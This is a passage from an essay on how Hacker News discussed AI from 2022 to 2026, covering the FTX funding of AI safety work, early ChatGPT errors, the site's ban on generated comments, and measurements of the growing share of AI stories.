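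The rise in pessimism is believable, but it doesn't measure the belief that AI will kill everyone. A complaint about chatbot errors or lost programming jobs could also count as pessimism, and people who think AI is useless usually don't fear that it will take over. Because the project scored only top comments, its results also reflect what voters and the ranking software promoted. Some of the rise may come from there being more AI stories to be gloomy about. The single AI judge may also read a sarcastic comment from 2011 differently from one written in 2026, and easygenes reported no check against human readers.

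### FTX and the money behind AI safety

Cryptocurrency was already a large subject on Hacker News before FTX failed. The most commented story on the June list, with 972 comments, was about layoffs at Coinbase, another exchange. FTX's bankruptcy in November became part of the AI debate because of the Future Fund, the part of FTX's charitable foundation that paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects.

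The fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. AI safety was one of its main causes, and Christiano's Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million, which it later decided to return. FTX itself had invested about $500 million in the AI company Anthropic. The fund's team resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that they had fundamental questions about the honesty of the business that had supplied the money, and that many grants they had promised would probably go unpaid.

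Critics concluded that the FTX affair discredited effective altruism, though it is hard to say how common this view was on Hacker News. The criticism has a fair amount of merit. Leading effective altruists had encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried to get rich in order to give money away, and they and he had benefited from each other's reputations. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Most people who received grants had no way of knowing about the fraud, but a movement that prides itself on careful reasoning about risk had depended heavily on one donor whose business it did not understand.

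The other conclusion, that FTX discredited the argument for AI risk, doesn't follow from the first. None of the argument's five premises involves Bankman-Fried, and Yudkowsky was making versions of it long before FTX opened in 2019. Rejecting the argument because of who funded research on it is the same mistake as rejecting Lemoine's claim because he was a priest.

The money does matter if someone takes the risk seriously mainly because experts do. Funders decide who can work on a subject full-time, and people rarely build a career on a danger they consider imaginary. Both are reasons to give the experts' agreement less weight and examine their arguments more closely. The Future Fund made some effort to correct for this in September 2022, when it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of AI risk, in either direction.

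A better version of the charge is about how Bankman-Fried reasoned. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said that, with some caveats, he would play, and keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02). After ten rounds the expected value is up by about 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is about 0.1%.

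Some arguments for working on AI risk do use this kind of calculation, multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives. People who distrust it after FTX have good reason to distrust those arguments too. But Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought the probability was large, and a risk of 10% or more is serious without that calculation. Horror at Bankman-Fried's game is, if anything, a reason to be more reluctant to let AI companies play it.

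## ChatGPT: the arguments at launch and how far the site changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

Hacker News users did not treat the launch as a turning point either. The announcement received 408 points, not far above the 252 that Plushcap lists for a new version of GPT-3 released two days earlier. Interest grew as people tried the chatbot. The round-up *ChatGPT* (2022), published on 5 December, quotes the technology writer Ben Thompson, who pointed out that the underlying GPT-3 technology was two years old. He suspected that ChatGPT mattered because it was free and easy to use, so people could test it themselves instead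 of reading other people's examples.

Their tests gave mixed results. ChatGPT scored 32 out of 36 on the written part of a computer science exam for American high-school students. But it also gave Thompson's daughter a confident and completely wrong answer about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, with a citation.

### "A plausible idiot"

In early December, Hacker News users argued at length about an article on using ChatGPT and other AI programs to invent a startup. The programs had supplied everything from the sales pitch to a logo that read something like "Cloaud ShiVore". One sceptic called ChatGPT "a plausible idiot", whose answers were right often enough to impress people who didn't know a subject but too often wrong to rely on.

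The sceptic had asked ChatGPT to convert 32 to binary. The correct answer is 100000. ChatGPT gave several faulty methods and wrong answers such as 0100 (which is 4), and did no better after the user objected.

Other failures were more worrying. A commenter's wife, a physician, found ChatGPT's medical answers almost always wrong in subtle but dangerous ways, and a doctor from another specialty would have missed some of the errors. Someone else asked how many people spoke French before the Revolution, and requested sources. ChatGPT answered that 36 million people spoke French as their first language in 1783, but France had about 28 million inhabitants, perhaps half of whom could speak it. One of the cited books did not exist, though its supposed author had written one with a similar title.

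A commenter replying to the binary example blamed tokenisation. Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens (common words and fragments of words) and replaces each with a number. The string 101, for instance, might become "10" and "1". The model's input then contains no direct record of the separate digits. This also helps explain why ChatGPT was bad at the word game Wordle. Given the pattern E?E?T, it suggested words that didn't fit, some six letters long.

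Developers accept this weakness because tokens give the model fewer units to process than characters would. A token of English averages roughly four characters, so a model that can handle 4,000 tokens at once can take in about 16,000 characters, rather than the 4,000 it could if every character were a token.

The same commenter expected a model that reads raw bytes, such as ByT5, to do the conversion almost perfectly. That was too optimistic, since access to the digits doesn't teach a model to divide by two. Tokenisation explains the Wordle failure well but the binary failure only partly, and it doesn't explain ChatGPT's failure on a puzzle that another user tried. In the puzzle, the user had six tokens (here a currency) and owed one to a friend, who had two. Could they together buy a toy that cost seven? They could, because they had eight between them and paying the debt wouldn't change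 the total. ChatGPT subtracted the debt without adding it to the friend's share, arrived at seven, and answered that seven was not enough for a toy that cost seven. When the user quoted this sentence back and asked if it was logical, ChatGPT answered that it was.

Someone defended the answer as about average for human reasoning. Another commenter replied that people make such mistakes, but stop when they find themselves arguing that seven is less than seven. After more prompting, ChatGPT produced an admission of its error, with an explanation. OpenAI had advertised its ability to "admit its mistakes", but one commenter pointed out that users could just as easily get it to admit to mistakes it had not made.

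### The case for being impressed

The enthusiasts had good evidence too. One programmer gave ChatGPT a short sample of a notation they had designed the previous month and asked for another example. The result was correctly formatted and sensibly used parts of the notation in places where the sample had not. Since the notation was private, ChatGPT could not have found the answer on a web page, which is a strong reply to those who called it a better search engine. Another user, who was starting a jigsaw puzzle company, took about half the website's text from ChatGPT, including lines that made both founders laugh.

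Some enthusiasts accused the sceptics of moving the goalposts. They said chess had been a mark of intelligence until computers mastered it, then the quiz show Jeopardy!, and now sceptics were dismissing programming and poetry too. A sceptic answered that people once thought lifting heavy objects required muscles, but nobody concluded from hydraulic machinery that machines have muscles. The reply is fair, but it only concerns the word "intelligence", much as the April dispute over DALL-E 2 had partly concerned the word "create". An employer can choose between a machine and human workers without deciding whether the machine is intelligent.

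In the most useful comment in the thread, a user observed that AI is useful "to the degree that being wrong is okay". A person can skim ten bad poems and keep the eleventh, but a self-driving car has to get through a junction on its first try. This fits most of the examples on both sides. The puzzle company could discard dull slogans without harm, while the physician's patients would not have known which advice was wrong.

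Human critics could be wrong as well. One user asked if the Moon would be dangerous to stand near after someone compressed it to the size of a football. ChatGPT answered that its gravity would crush a person. The user doubted this because the Moon's mass would not change. But gravity also depends on distance from the centre:

force = G × (mass 1 × mass 2) / distance²

ChatGPT's warning was right, and another commenter explained the principle. A person on the Moon's surface is about 1,737 km from its centre. One metre from the centre of the compressed Moon, the pull would be roughly three trillion times as strong as it is on that surface.

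Users also tested a claim that ChatGPT could imitate people on the site, after it wrote a convincing notice in the style of dang, the moderator. Terretta repeated the request with a different name, then with no name, then without mentioning Hacker News, and finally without a topic. Each prompt produced a similar notice about how to behave in the thread, so dang's name had made little difference. A commenter called eropple got an equally bland imitation of tptacek, one of the site's best-known users, and said tptacek would have to be "clinically dead" to write it.

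### Were the models near their limit?

Several sceptics thought that models like ChatGPT had little room to improve. "There is a reason why you aren't seeing GPT-4," one commenter wrote. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months later.

Another December commenter had tried to use ChatGPT to write small scripts in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and compared it to a child who needs supervision. In November 2026, Willison, in *47 posts tagged "hacker-news"*, described giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a much harder job in the same language. The model had used a graphics library to build him a three-dimensional Fabergé egg with a sea-slug theme, and he asked it to rebuild the egg without the library. It did, though the two versions were not identical. One example can't measure four years of progress, but this one would not have been possible if the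 models of 2022 had been close to the limit of what such models could do.

The commenter haldujai, who used language models in research, made a more careful version of the claim, arguing that "more training" alone would not fix them because they lacked knowledge. This version has held up better. Developers trained later models much more, but they also connected them to search engines, calculators and other software. In the startup thread, one commenter had asked how anyone could make ChatGPT use outside software when nobody could get it to do arithmetic reliably. OpenAI announced plugins to connect ChatGPT to such software in March 2023. Other commenters had suggested letting the model run its own code, read the error messages and try again, which is roughly how programming agents such as Claude Code now work.

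### The rule on generated comments

One commenter in the startup thread predicted that people would use ChatGPT to infiltrate social networks, "including this one", and collect karma. In a December thread about how the chatbot worked, which Hacker Q&A reproduced, the user oars wrote that high-quality answers were the reason to visit Hacker News and hoped ChatGPT would not one day write them all.

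That month users called for a ban on generated comments. dang replied that they were "already banned" and linked to nine earlier explanations, the oldest from March 2019. The moderators had banned a few accounts that seemed to be posting generated comments, and dang was willing to continue despite "a margin of error". But he thought the best solution was for people to write better: "Whatever ChatGPT (or similar) can generate, humans need to do better."

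A user called swader999 soon used the replies to test whether people could recognize AI-written comments. The first was a smooth paragraph about the limitations of current chatbots and the possibility of future advances. chirau was "pretty sure" that a bot had written it. jacquesm, who thought that language models might improve as chess computers had, asked whether chirau was sure or only pretty sure. swader999 then denied it, writing, "I am a real person with my own thoughts, opinions, and beliefs." Others noted the odd tone and lack of content, and ljm found the writing very different from the account's earlier comments. One person suspected that a human was imitating ChatGPT to make a point. swader999 later confessed, "Ok, y'all passed the test! This was all open ai."

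The group did well, but the test was fairly easy. swader999 used ChatGPT's default style in a thread where everyone was looking for it, and readers could compare the text with the account's earlier comments. When a generated comment fools everybody, nobody confesses to it, so successes like this can't show how many others readers missed.

mhb gave a better reason for the ban than the quality of the prose. Readers decide how far to trust a comment partly by who wrote it. Since ChatGPT could be confidently wrong, they would have to check everything it produced, and the person who saved a few minutes by pasting it would be passing the work to them. A trusted user could vouch for a generated comment, but would then be risking their own reputation on it.

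The ban stayed out of the written guidelines for more than three years. In 2025 dang said this was because it arguably followed from the existing rules, the technology was changing quickly, and users were handling the problem "pretty well". In December 2025 embedding-shape objected in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden* that newcomers could learn of the rule only by breaking it or watching someone else break it. The thread got 962 points.

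tptacek defended the old arrangement by comparing Hacker News to a "common law system", in which moderators' past comments serve as precedents. A long list of rules would go unread, he argued, and people would quibble over its wording. He also warned that users were already accusing one another of posting AI text when the spelling mistakes made it obvious that a person had written it. Another commenter worried that a ban might catch people who quoted a chatbot because the discussion was about chatbots.

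embedding-shape's side won. The written rule of March 2026 covers AI-edited comments as well as generated ones, so it goes further than dang's answer of 2022, which did not mention editing. Users gave the announcement slightly more points than they had given GPT-4.

### How much of the site became about AI

Zach Perkel, who works on applied AI at Fractal, counted the AI stories that reached the site's top ten. According to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025), he found 89 in the last quarter of 2022, 174 in the first quarter of 2023, and 337 in just the first half of the third quarter of 2025.

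The 2025 figure looks high. Perkel's collection averages about ten stories a day, so 337 in 46 days would mean that about seven in ten were about AI. In the thread about his post on frontpage, debesyla counted six AI stories among thirty on the front page one weekend, and six among 29 a day later. righthand had once counted thirteen. AI stories may cluster near the top, or the language model that Perkel used to classify stories may have counted too many as AI. The same model labelled 42% of that quarter's AI stories negative, which fits the growing pessimism that easygenes reported, but users disagreed about what "negative" meant.

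Voting does not affect counts of all submissions. According to mahl.me, AI appeared in 3.5% of titles in May 2022, 15.2% in May 2023 and 24.8% in May 2026, or about 28, 131 and 233 submissions a day. Total submissions grew by less than a fifth over those four years, so most of the increase in AI submissions came from AI's larger share.

A stricter count in *How much of Hacker News is AI?* (beekthos, 2026) includes only titles with "AI" as a separate word, so "OpenAI" and "ChatGPT" don't qualify. These titles made up 0.8% of new submissions in January 2022, the lowest month in five years, and 15.9% in February 2026. The share for 2026 so far was 14.4%, or 21.9% with a longer list of words that includes the names of models and companies.

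AI stories were more common at the top of the front page. lcamtuf examined the top five stories for each day of February 2026 and found only three days without news about language models. If AI's share of those stories had matched its share in the broader count, about eight days would have had none (0.781⁵ × 28). Voting and the ranking software evidently lifted AI stories, though lcamtuf judged each story by hand and may also have recognised some that a list of words would miss.

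### ChatGPT or GPT-4?

FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, a summary of Perkel's analysis, attributes the jump between 2022 and 2023 to GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT, on the theory that developers cared more about better tools than about hype. The mahl.me figures can't separate the effects of the two releases, because both fall between May 2022 and May 2023.

The scores on Plushcap at first seem to favour GPT-4:

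| Thread | Date | Points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ChatGPT: Optimizing language models for dialogue | 30 November 2022 | 408 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 1 February 2023 | 1,155 |
| Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs | 1 March 2023 | 1,423 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 4,091 |
| ChatGPT Plugins | 23 March 2023 | 1,875 |

GPT-4's release got ten times as many points as ChatGPT's launch. But six weeks before that release, the announcement of a paid ChatGPT subscription had drawn almost three times the launch's score, so OpenAI was by then getting much more attention from users.

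The monthly count supports the earlier date. According to beekthos, the share of titles containing "AI" first passed 5% in February 2023, before GPT-4 was released, and did not pass 10% until May 2025. The image models of 2022 may have caused some of the earlier rise. So may the chatbots that Microsoft and Google announced in February 2023, though both companies were responding to ChatGPT.

Going by Perkel's own numbers, GPT-4 is also unlikely to have been the main cause of the increase. It was available for only the last 18 days of the first quarter of 2023. If AI stories had continued at the previous quarter's rate until its release, there would have been about 70. The other 104 would have had to appear in those 18 days, at almost six a day, or more than half of the top ten. It's much more likely that the increase began during the winter, with ChatGPT, and that GPT-4 then added to it.

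Neither release explains the growth since 2025, when AI began to change what people could make as well as what they discussed. Posts labelled "Show HN", in which users present their own projects, have increased from 805 a month to 4,199 since late 2022, beekthos reports, while all submissions grew only 1.3-fold. About a quarter of Show HN posts mention AI in the title, a share that has barely changed, but many more of the projects were probably built with it. In *Show HN submissions tripled and are now mostly vibe-coded*, hubraumhugo (2026) examined 500 project pages for design habits typical of AI-written code and attributed the increase to tools such as Claude Code. hubraumhugo also noted that moderators had restricted Show HN posts from new accounts because of the volume.
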